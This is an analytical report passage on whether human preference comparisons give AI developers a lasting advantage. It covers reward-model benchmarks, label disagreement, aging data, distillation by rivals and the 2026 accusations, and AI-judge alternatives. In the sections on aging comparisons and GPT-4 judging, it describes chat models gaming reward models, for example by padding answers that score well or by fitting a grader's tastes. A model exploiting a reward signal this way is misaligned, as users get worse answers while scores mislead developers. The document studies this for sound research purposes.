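Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found a similar plateau in *RewardBench 2*. In their benchmark, reward models must pick the one good answer out of four, on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with results in best-of-n sampling. The researchers also used 17 reward models to train chat models with reinforcement learning. Very poor reward models gave worse results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced chat models of similar quality, as long as the reward model suited the model being trained. Meta's assumption therefore seems safer when developers use a reward model to select answers than when they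 use it for reinforcement learning.

The largest of these experiments used about 15 million comparisons. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, took them from votes on Stack Exchange and trained reward models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. The results depended on the test:

- **Flawed answers.** More data steadily improved every model's ability to spot factual errors and answers that were well written but irrelevant or incomplete.
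- **Questions with known answers.** The largest model kept improving on mathematics, code and factual knowledge. The smallest did not improve on any of these tests.
- **Matters of preference.** No model kept getting better at predicting the choices of Arena voters, the expert judges behind HelpSteer2, or GPT-4.

Wang and colleagues suspected that Stack Exchange voters and the other judges preferred different kinds of answers. As training went on, their reward models relied less on length and formatting, while some test judges still favoured long or elaborate answers. Adjusting for style accounted for part of the result, but they could not explain why more data still did not help.

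Early in training, one reward model in the same experiment was right 82% of the time when voters preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of the time when they preferred the shorter one. Further training slowly raised the second figure without lowering the first. The model had quickly learned that voters usually prefer longer answers, and most of the later data went towards learning the exceptions. This resembles Hagiu and Wright's point that data stays valuable for longer when rare cases matter.

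Public votes also provided much of the benefit of a large preference dataset. Wang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter reward models and used them to choose among a chat model's answers to the ArenaHard prompts. The chosen answers scored 65.9 when the reward model was trained on about 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2, and 72.4 when it was trained on a different set of about 800,000. Training on Stack Exchange votes before HelpSteer2 raised the score from 65.9 to 70.3, about two-thirds of the way to 72.4.

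### How disagreement limits accuracy

OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which limits how accurate a reward model can appear to be. Suppose that every comparison has a correct choice, the one most people would make, and that each judge independently makes it with probability q. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.73

This gives a q of about 0.84. A reward model that always predicted the majority's choice would match a single judge only about 84% of the time, and further training could not raise that figure.

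A developer can get more reliable labels by asking three people and taking the majority. At least two of them choose correctly with probability

q³ + 3q²(1 − q) = 0.93

Collecting three judgements on each pair costs three times as much as collecting one. The developer could spend the same money on one judgement each for three different pairs, which would cover more prompts.

The 84% ceiling applies to measured accuracy, and a reward model can be better than its measured accuracy suggests. Individual labeling mistakes partly cancel out over many related comparisons, which helps explain why Aouad and colleagues still saw improvement with a third of the labels reversed. OpenAI's reward models predicted its own contractors' choices 72% of the time. If the models' errors were independent of the contractors' errors, the models would have matched the contractors' majority view about 82% of the time,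 nearly as often as an individual contractor did.

The calculation assumes that every comparison is equally hard, which is clearly wrong. On Meta's test data, its helpfulness reward model was right 63% of the time overall, but 81% when annotators had marked one answer as significantly better and only 55% when they could hardly tell the two apart. Meta argued that the clear cases matter most for improving the chat model, so a reward model with a low average may still be useful.

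Judges also make the same mistakes as each other. If most people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, a majority of three judges will usually prefer it too. More comparisons from similar judges will reinforce that bias in the reward model.

Some disagreement reflects real differences in taste. Suppose 84% of users want short answers, 16% want detailed ones, and every user always chooses accordingly. Two randomly chosen users would agree only 73% of the time, even though nobody had made a mistake. A vote among three judges would remove most of the minority's preferences from the data. To serve both groups, a developer would need to know who made each choice or what that person wanted. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert lists whether disagreement is noise or signal among the field's open questions.

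### Why comparisons go out of date

A reward model trained on an old model's answers can misjudge a new model's answers even if the original judges made no mistakes. The problem develops in stages:

1. Judges compare answers from the old model. Many of the worse answers contain obvious faults, such as ignoring part of the question.
2. The reward model learns which features distinguished the better answers from the worse ones. If the more complete answers were usually longer, it may learn to favour length.
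3. Training removes many of the obvious faults from the chat model. Its new answers are nearly all complete, and they differ in subtler ways that the old comparisons seldom covered.
4. The reward model has to guess how to score these unfamiliar answers. It may now favour the longer of two complete answers, although the extra length is padding.
5. Further training makes the padded answers more common because they score well, so the chat model moves towards the reward model's errors.

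Meta warned that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" if it is not trained on the kind of answers a newer chat model gives. It therefore collected comparisons of answers from the latest versions of Llama 2's chat model before training each new one. A comparison could include answers from both the latest version and the one before it, which also showed whether the latest version was better.

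Differences in post-training and prompts between a reward model and a chat model also matter. In Malik and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments, the chat model was an instruction-tuned version of Tülu 3. Reward models built from Meta's Llama Instruct often failed to improve it, even when they had high benchmark scores. Tülu 3 and Llama Instruct share a base model, so a difference in post-training alone was enough to cause these failures. Results also fell sharply when the reward model and chat model were trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to "take the recipe" for a good reward model and build their own version.

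Lambert's textbook cites this study as evidence that on-policy comparisons matter. The support is indirect because the researchers varied the reward model's starting point and training prompts, not the age of the comparisons. The results do show that a rival could not count on a leader's finished reward model working.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested more directly whether old comparisons are still useful. They ran four rounds of RLHF on a small chat model, each time collecting comparisons of its latest answers to 1,000 prompts. Training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only those from the latest round. Improvement slowed after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

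Old comparisons kept some value in this experiment, but part of the benefit may have come from having more data, since by the fourth round the combined set was four times as large as the latest batch. When the researchers kept the total fixed by sampling from every round, the results were worse than with the full collection. The experiment also used a simulated judge whose preferences never changed, whereas Lambert points out in his lecture that people's preferences depend on context and drift during and after labelling, which is a problem for training on old labels repeatedly.

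### Prompts and written answers

Written answers age more slowly than comparisons because they are less tied to a particular model. They still lose their value as models learn to write equally good answers. In Meta's check, Llama 2's instruction-tuned model often did.

In machine translation, for example, human editors' corrections can become partly outdated because the company may have a better system by the time developers use them. *StalePO* (2026) describes such edits as typically worse than the current system's output on most measures of quality, but better in the few areas where that system is weak. Training a model to imitate them would fix some errors and bring back others. The corrections remain useful if the developer can train the model on the editor's choices without teaching it to copy the whole translation.

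Prompts are probably the most durable part of an archive, because a developer can give old prompts to a new model and ask people to judge the new answers. Hou and colleagues' results suggest that a varied collection of prompts is especially valuable. Lambert lists prompts among the main things developers still use human data for, along with tasks at the limit of what models can do.

Even so, collecting more prompts does not always help. In one experiment in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), performance fell as the share of newly collected training data rose from 10% to 20% and then 50%. The study's explanation is that good prompts are scarce. Prompts can also become too easy for newer models, or stop reflecting what users ask.

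### An advantage in continual collection

A simple calculation shows how little protection an archive gives if comparisons age quickly. Suppose a leader collects C comparisons a month and they lose half their value every H months. A rival that starts collecting at the same rate will, after t months, have a stock equivalent to

(C × H / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−t/H))

fresh comparisons. With 100,000 comparisons a month and a half-life of six months, a long-established leader's stock would never be worth more than about 870,000 fresh ones. The rival would have half as much after six months and three-quarters after a year. If Aouad and colleagues' curve also holds at this scale, the rival would already have about 92% of the leader's improvement after six months, again compared with a reward model trained on 600 comparisons.

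These rates are invented, but the result does not depend much on the exact numbers. As comparisons age, the leader loses its head start, and only a company that can keep collecting faster or better than others has an advantage. That advantage comes mostly from the skill and organisation that Schulman described, and much less from the comparisons already collected.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta continually collected human judgments for its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta produced 15 versions between January 2024 and September 2025, about one every six weeks. After each release, annotators judged answers in new conversations. Meta updated its reward models and used recent conversations to rebuild the set of high-scoring answers it trained the next version on. It also changed the questions it asked annotators as new faults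 appeared.

Seven of the eight versions Meta released to the public increased engagement in week-long tests with randomly selected users. The tests measured each version as a whole, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from fresh comparisons. Engagement is also a different goal from the accuracy and usefulness people expect of a general assistant.

A developer with several years of records could measure directly how fast comparisons lose value. It would take equal-sized batches collected for the current model and for models one, two and three versions older, with similar prompts and similarly skilled judges. It would train a separate reward model on each batch, use each reward model to train a copy of the current chat model, and have people compare the resulting chat models without knowing which was which. Varying the amount of fresh data would then show how many fresh comparisons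 help as much as a given number of old ones. If 100,000 year-old comparisons helped as much as 20,000 fresh ones, they would have kept 20% of their value, which implies a half-life of about five months.

The developer should also ask current judges to compare the old pairs again. If their choices often differed from the original ones, changing tastes or instructions would explain some of the loss. If their choices matched but the old data still trained the new model poorly, the main cause would be the change in the model's answers. In that case, the developer should measure the half-life in model versions instead of months, because each substantial change to the model would make the archive less valuable, however recent the judgements were.

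## Whether rivals can copy the benefit from a model's outputs

A company can keep its preference comparisons private, but it has to let customers use the model it trained on them. A rival can become a customer, save the model's answers and train its own model on them. Experiments in 2023 showed that this copies a model's style cheaply. In 2025 DeepSeek showed that it can also copy reasoning ability, at least when the new model is trained on the original model's written-out reasoning. American companies now accuse Chinese ones of copying their models this way on a huge scale, but nobody has published evidence of how much the accused companies gained.

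### Turning a rival's answers into training data

An outsider can distill a model in four steps:

1. It collects prompts that cover the behaviour it wants.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, the *teacher*, and saves the answers.
3. It throws out bad answers, for instance by checking solutions to mathematics problems or running code.
4. It trains its own model, the *student*, to reproduce the remaining answers, just as if people had written them.

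The student is not trained on the human comparisons used to train the teacher, but the teacher's answers reflect them. If judges regularly preferred answers that corrected a false premise, the teacher will tend to correct false premises, and so will a student trained on enough of its answers.

Text alone carries less information than the teacher has. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, traces the method to an older technique in which the student learns the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. For each token, training minimises

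loss = −Σ q(k) × ln p(k)

where q(k) is the teacher's probability for token k, p(k) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the teacher gives "however" 60%, "but" 30% and "yet" 10%. A student that sees all three numbers learns that "but" would also have been reasonable. A rival that sees only the text learns that the teacher wrote "however", and the loss shrinks to −ln p("however"), the same as in ordinary instruction tuning.

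Another weakness of training on the teacher's text is that the student is trained to continue the teacher's words but in use has to continue its own. One mistake can lead to text unlike anything in the training answers, where another mistake is more likely. Suppose each token has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong until the first mistake, and every token after that is wrong. A 100-token answer will then contain about 0.5 wrong tokens on average, and a 1,000-token answer about 48.

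*On-policy distillation* reduces this problem by having the student write and the teacher assess each token. Lambert cautions that the theory of compounding errors is only an analogy for language models, but he lists several recent Chinese models whose developers used newer forms of teacher-student training. These methods rely on the teacher's probabilities and often require both models to split text into tokens the same way, so a company can distill its own models more effectively than a rival can from outside.

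A student model trained on a teacher model's outputs most easily learns tone, layout, length and habits of refusal, because they show in so many answers. It can also learn ways of reasoning if the teacher writes its reasoning out. It doesn't receive facts that nobody asked about, the answers that judges rejected, or the developer's knowledge of how to build the next model. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) said that distillation cannot steal a whole model but can let a developer speed up or skip some phases of training. Toner heads a security research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

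### The imitation models of 2023

In March 2023, Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had generated from 175 hand-written tasks. The data cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. Five of the researchers compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written them. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

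A group led by Berkeley researchers released Vicuna later that month. They spent about $300 training a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. On 80 questions judged by GPT-4, Vicuna reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's score. Sernau's Google memo cited this result as parity with Bard.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested whether models could match ChatGPT by training on its outputs. They trained models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitations' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, but the imitations hardly improved on their base models in tests of factual knowledge and coding. Adding more general ChatGPT data didn't improve those results, but using a larger base model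 did.

The student models had learned to write confident, well-organised answers like ChatGPT's, but their answers often contained wrong facts. They had also picked up some of its caution and produced less toxic text than the base model. Crowd workers judging quickly could see the style more easily than the errors.

Imitating ChatGPT worked much better on a narrow task than it did broadly. When Gudibande and colleagues trained models on ChatGPT's answers to questions resembling those in a particular factual test, the models' scores on that test rose clearly. The researchers concluded that copying ChatGPT broadly would take an enormous amount of data, and that open developers would do better to improve their base models.

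The correction was more reassuring about OpenAI's lead in ability than about the value of its preference comparisons. Early preference data had mainly made answers more pleasing and better suited to what users wanted. The imitation models gained much of this benefit for a few hundred dollars, although their 70% rating counted ties in their favour.

### Why DeepSeek-R1's students learned to reason

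In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, along with six smaller models trained on R1's outputs. To make the smaller models, DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning problems. It did not use reinforcement learning on the smaller models.

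The table gives DeepSeek's results on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Every answer is a whole number, so a pleasing style does not raise the score.

| Model | Problems solved on the first attempt (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 |
| Qwen 32B, after reinforcement learning of its own | 47.0 |
| Qwen 7B, trained on R1's outputs | 55.5 |
| Qwen 32B, trained on R1's outputs | 72.6 |
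| R1 | 79.8 |

The two 32B models started from the same base model. The one trained on R1's outputs performed much better than the one trained by trial and error, and took far less computing power to train.

Several things had changed since 2023. Alpaca's examples mostly showed finished answers, while R1's showed the steps, including checks and abandoned attempts. DeepSeek could filter out reasoning that led to a wrong result, which is hard to do with general conversation. It also concentrated on skills with checkable answers, and the exception in Gudibande and colleagues' study had already suggested that imitation could work for these.

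The student models were stronger too, since developers had trained the newer Qwen and Llama base models on more than ten times as much text as the first LLaMA. Distillation datasets had also grown, by Lambert's estimates, from around 10 million training tokens in Alpaca to around 10 billion in OpenThoughts 3, a public reasoning collection from 2025. DeepSeek's experiment doesn't show which of these changes mattered most.

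DeepSeek's distillation of R1 doesn't show how well a rival could copy a closed model. DeepSeek had complete access to R1's reasoning and to the prompts it wanted to use, and it released R1 under a licence that allows others to distill it. DeepSeek added in its report that moving beyond the existing frontier might still need stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Copying can save a follower a great deal of work, but the follower still depends on another developer to build the model it copies.

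### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent the House of Representatives' select committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and describing new methods of evading OpenAI's defences (Taipei Times, 2026). FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) adds that DeepSeek employees allegedly reached OpenAI's models through third-party routers and unauthorised resellers.

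Eleven days later, Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The last column below converts the alleged exchanges into tokens, using an invented figure of 2,000 tokens per exchange.

| Company | Alleged exchanges | What the requests targeted | Tokens at 2,000 each |
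|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against rubrics, politically sensitive questions | 0.3 billion |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | 6.8 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | 26 billion |

If the counts are right, MiniMax collected an amount of text comparable to the largest public distillation datasets. DeepSeek collected far less, about as many exchanges as Anthropic's 2022 dataset had comparisons. But some of DeepSeek's requests came closest to copying preference data directly, because they had Claude grade answers as a reward model would.

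Anthropic attributed the campaigns using IP addresses, payment patterns and other account data, in some cases with corroboration from industry partners. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. It also reported that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

The US government then adopted the accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that in April Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, warned of campaigns to obtain American capabilities cheaply. ASIS International notes that Kratsios qualified this in his memo, writing that the resulting products could appear comparable on "select benchmarks".

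In September, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, the advisory alleges that Moonshot drew on 18 American models for Kimi K2 and K3.

China's commerce ministry rejected the charges the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a normal and neutral technique and accused Washington of double standards, saying some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry had made the same accusation in July, referring to "many" American firms, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

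### What the public evidence establishes

The best public evidence that Chinese developers have trained on the outputs of American models comes from their own papers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model and building 10,750 examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2025 to generate training material for smaller Qwen models.

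These open descriptions of research projects show that the practice exists and works well enough for industrial use, but not that anyone ran the secret campaigns Anthropic describes. Anthropic explained how it identified the companies but didn't publish the underlying records. Its account is specific and the agencies support it, so some large-scale collection seems likely. Outsiders can't verify the counts or see which answers were used to train a released model.

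The claim that distillation explains China's progress is weaker. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported jointly with the select committee on China that much of the country's "apparent progress" rested on extracted capabilities. Toner thought distillation was unlikely to be the primary factor and pointed to the inventiveness of Chinese researchers.

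Everyone making these claims has interests at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China. The Chinese ministry was defending its own industry.

Its countercharge also mixes different practices. A well-documented American case is Cursor's coding model Composer 2.5, which Lambert describes as fine-tuned from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot had published that model's parameters, so Cursor could build on them without collecting answers through disguised accounts. The case is evidence that American companies benefit from Chinese work, but not that they copied a closed model against its owner's terms.

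### What a leader can do to prevent copying

According to AsiaOne, OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms restrict it unless the customer has permission. But distillation isn't illegal in itself, and a contract is hard to enforce against someone who signed up under another name. Trade-secret law might offer more protection. Toner lists human rankings and ratings among the data that companies keep secret, and suggests that using distillation to recreate a competitor's training data could count as improperly obtaining a trade secret.

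Developers can also hide the kind of reasoning that made R1's outputs so useful for training other models. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason. The Shanghai researchers trained on o1's answers anyway. A rival can also ask a model to explain its answers, and Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers. Such an explanation may not match how the model reached the answer, but training on it can still help if the steps are correct.

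Limits on accounts and regions make copying harder. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so buyers there go through resellers. Anthropic describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. The company has built systems to detect coordinated or repetitive requests, tightened identity checks, and shared information with other developers. It is also working on ways to make its outputs less useful for training without making them worse for customers, which will be difficult because clear, correct explanations are valuable to both customers and distillers. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory describes distillers that already check their data for signs of such countermeasures.

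Just Security argues that technical defences haven't been enough, and proposes trade restrictions and sanctions that escalate in stages. The House committees also want to penalise illicit extraction. Toner warns that strict blocking would catch legitimate customers and could make American companies less competitive, and prefers measures such as sharing information about threats, which also help against other misuse. Even if distillation were blocked, rivals could still steal the data. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* treats distillation and theft together as threats to the value of specialised datasets.

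A company could keep rivals from training on its best model's outputs by using that model only internally. Lambert notes that laboratories often train a large model for internal use and distill it into others. The company would give up the revenue from selling the large model, and rivals could still train on the outputs of the smaller models it sells.

### How far open models trail closed ones

If copying were quick and complete, open-weight models should lag only briefly behind closed ones. Epoch AI measured this lag on its capabilities index from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

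That test is lenient toward open models, because it counts one as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of calculations on resampled benchmark scores. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, which the best open models would take about seven months to gain at the 13.3 points a year that Ivanov found.

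Other measures give similar or longer lags:

- **Cybersecurity.** Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute had found four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).
- **Private tests.** *How far behind are open models?* estimates a lag of eight to ten months on benchmarks whose questions are secret, compared with four to six months on public ones.
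- **A developer's own estimate.** DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind the frontier, as Lawfare reports.

The difference between private and public test results is probably the most revealing. Epoch AI suggests it arises because open developers tune their models more aggressively for public benchmarks. Narrow imitation could produce the same difference, since a student model improves most on the kinds of problem its developer chose to copy. The true lag may also be longer than measured because closed developers don't always release their strongest models.

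A lag of four to ten months fits the head-start view reasonably well, but it reflects everything that helps or hinders open developers, not only distillation. They also do their own pretraining and research, learn from published methods and hire experienced people. Chip shortages hold some of them back. Lawfare reports that DeepSeek delayed V4 after failing to train it on Huawei processors, a problem distillation would not have solved. Google and OpenAI have also released open-weight models, and they can use their own closed models as teachers without breaking anyone's terms.

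Estimates of training compute are also hard to interpret as evidence of copying. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, close to GPT-5's 150 in August 2025, with less than a tenth of the estimated training compute. Copying could explain some of the difference in compute, but so could better methods, a more efficient design or an error in the compute estimate for GPT-5, which Epoch AI labels speculative.

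### Evidence that would isolate the effect of copying

A company that has used a rival's outputs could measure their value directly. It would train three copies of one base model: one on its normal data, one on that data plus the rival's answers, and one on that data plus an equal number of answers from its own best model. The second copy's lead over the third on a set of test problems would be the benefit of using the rival's answers instead of its own model's. People would need to write the problems after training, so that none could be in the training data. The test would still miss accidental copying, because base models are now trained on web pages that contain a lot of chatbot text.

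A developer could test whether a rival is training on its model's answers by adding rare, harmless patterns to the answers it gives suspicious accounts. It would then check whether the rival's next model reproduces those patterns more often than expected by chance. A positive result would show that the answers had entered the rival's training data, but not how much they had improved the model.

A successful crackdown on copying would give better evidence of how copying affects rivals' performance. Suppose a developer cut off nearly all copying of its coding answers, and over the next year its rivals' lag in coding grew from four months to seven. If their lag in skills that nobody had been copying grew from five months to six over the same period, the crackdown would account for about two of the three extra months in coding. The comparison with uncopied skills is needed because other changes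 could also widen the lag. For example, AsiaOne reports that Washington announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips in November 2026, and a chip shortage could slow progress in every skill.

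## Whether AI judges and written principles can replace human comparisons

A rival that cannot copy a leader's answers can still do preference training without paying human judges, by having a language model compare answers and training on its choices. In the few experiments where people assessed the finished chat models, AI feedback worked about as well as human feedback for summaries and ordinary conversation. There is much less evidence for difficult work, and the leading companies still pay people to judge answers.

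### How a model judges answers

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, described how Anthropic replaced people's judgements of harmfulness. A model first criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers, and Anthropic trained on the rewritten versions. Comparisons came next:

1. The model in training writes two answers to a prompt meant to provoke bad behaviour.
2. A judge model reads the conversation, one written principle and the two answers, labelled A and B.
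3. Software records the probability that the judge gives to "A" and to "B" as its next word.
4. The reward model trains on those probabilities, and the rest of the procedure is ordinary RLHF.

Anthropic wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison. One was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

A person's choice is simply A or B, but the judge model supplies a probability, q, that A is better. If the reward model predicts p, its loss is

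loss = −q × ln p − (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest when p equals q, which happens when A's score exceeds B's by ln(q / (1 − q)). The target gap is therefore 0.4 when the judge gives A a 60% probability of being better, and 4.6 when it gives 99%. When Anthropic had the judge reason in writing before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, and chat models trained on its choices gave more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better.

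Anthropic still used a lot of human data. It trained the reward model on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness. The model that rewrote the harmful answers had also been trained to be helpful using human comparisons.

Crowd workers found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for both qualities. But Anthropic had changed its instructions to workers since collecting those labels. The earlier workers had rewarded evasive replies, while Anthropic told those in the final test to prefer answers in which the assistant explained its objections. The assistant trained on human labels therefore did worse partly because its labels were out of date. This makes the comparison between human and AI labels less fair, but it also shows a practical benefit of written principles, which a developer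 can revise without buying new labels.

Too much training with this method made the assistant harsh towards users or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts.

### Direct tests against human feedback

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a Google study, compared human and AI judges more fairly. It used existing pairs of answers from OpenAI's summary project and Anthropic's early assistant. One set of small PaLM 2 models was trained on the original human choices, and another on the choices of a larger PaLM 2 model. People then assessed the results.

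| Task | Reward model accuracy, human labels | Reward model accuracy, AI labels | How people judged the chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | AI-trained model preferred 50% of the time (47% after adjusting for length) |
| Helpful conversation | 76.0% | 67.8% | AI-trained model preferred 52% of the time (50% after adjusting for length) |
| Harmless conversation | 72.1% | 69.7% | 88% of the AI-trained model's answers harmless, 76% of the human-trained model's |

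The reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting people's choices than those trained on human labels, but the resulting chat models were about equally good. Training on both kinds of label together gave no improvement over human labels alone. Malik and colleagues later also found that reward models of quite different accuracy produced chat models of similar quality.

A result of "about equally good" does not rule out a small advantage for human comparisons. The human evaluation used roughly 2,000 prompts across all the tests. Even if all of them had gone into a single comparison, the margin of error would have been about two percentage points. A 52% win rate corresponds to a 14-point lead on Arena's scale, which can matter when the leading models have similar scores.

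One comparison also unduly favors the AI judge. It agreed with people on 78% of summary pairs, while people in the original project agreed with each other 73–77% of the time. But Lee and colleagues had kept only pairs on which the human judge was confident, and those are easier to judge.

The judge did not need to be much stronger than the model it was training. When the two were the same size, people preferred the trained model's summaries 68% of the time over those of a baseline that had only learned to imitate Reddit users' summaries. With a larger judge, the figure was 71%. In another experiment, a model scored its own answers from 1 to 10 during training, and people preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 66% of the time in conversations testing helpfulness. This method does not rely on stored comparisons, which can go out of date.

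### GPT-4 as judge and examiner

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) applied AI feedback to a much wider range of requests. They collected about 64,000 prompts and had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The scores yielded some 340,000 comparison pairs, more than twice as many as in Anthropic's 2022 collection.

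On a sample of 400 pairs, with ties allowed, GPT-4 agreed with individual human annotators 59.7% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 55% to 58% of the time. Adding public human comparisons raised the average accuracy of Cui and colleagues' reward model from 66.8% to 71.0% on four tests of human preference. But three of those tests came from the same collections as the added data, and accuracy on the fourth rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%.

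In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) used these pairs to train a 7-billion-parameter chat model with no new human annotation. Preference training took a few hours. The model scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, while Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, trained with more than a million human comparisons, scored 6.86. Zephyr was much weaker than the leading closed models in mathematics and coding, and it scored eight points below Llama 2 on MMLU. Tunstall and colleagues did not address safety.

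GPT-4 had rated the training data and also graded MT-Bench, so a model that learned to give answers that GPT-4 rates highly would do well on that test whether or not users liked them. Cui and colleagues checked for this in their own chat model by having people judge 266 of its head-to-head comparisons. The model's average win rate was 64% according to people and 67% according to GPT-4, but the gaps were much wider on individual tests. People gave the model 68% on one where GPT-4 gave it 57%, and 46% on another where GPT-4 gave it 61%. GPT-4 also marked the model down too often on reasoning questions. An expert who worked out the correct answers to those questions got results close to those of the other human judges.

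### Recipes that use few human labels

Later projects kept some human judgements and used models to generate more. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a chat model made with about 20,000 human-annotated examples, half for instruction tuning and half for preferences. Synthetic data made up over 98% of the total. NVIDIA trained a reward model on its 10,000 human comparisons, then used it to rank new answers for preference sets of 160,000 and 300,000 examples. When a prompt had a checkable answer, software chose the preferred response instead.

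NVIDIA had first used a language model as the judge. On pairs that were hard to tell apart, that judge was right 54% of the time, while the reward model trained on human labels was right 87% of the time. Other AI judges did better on the same kind of pair, and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 81%. A small set of human labels was clearly worth having in 2024, but its advantage over the best available AI judge was much smaller than in NVIDIA's own comparison.

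In a comparison on 136 prompts, people preferred the finished model 28% of the time and a version of GPT-4 25% of the time, and called the rest ties. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. But Interconnects reported in 2024 that people did not generally consider the model as well tuned as Llama 3.1, for which Meta had bought far more human data. *ALMA* (2024) reports getting close to Meta's earlier Llama 3 Instruct with less than 1% of the usual human annotation, but GPT-4o and a reward model scored the results.

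The strongest evidence for keeping people involved comes from Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They gathered 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million. People checked a small set first. The researchers then identified the kinds of pair a reward model still got wrong, and AI judges labelled more of those, with similar human-checked examples in their prompts. After eight rounds and about a million pairs, the rest of the work was automatic. The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, 12 points above the best earlier open model.

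In a test of one round, AI judges working without human examples improved the reward model by 0.1 points, which could be noise. Human checking improved it by 2.3 points. Giving the AI judges similar human-checked examples produced a gain of 0.9 points.

The benefit of human checking depended on how people did it. In a separate experiment, annotators who saw only the conversation and two answers, as in an ordinary comparison, added 0.4 points. Those who also had search engines, AI assistants and detailed guidance for each pair added 3.2. Human input was valuable when people verified answers carefully, but their quick preferences were worth little more than AI ones. Liu and colleagues could not afford to use the newest reasoning models as judges at scale, so fully automatic labelling may work better now than it did for them.

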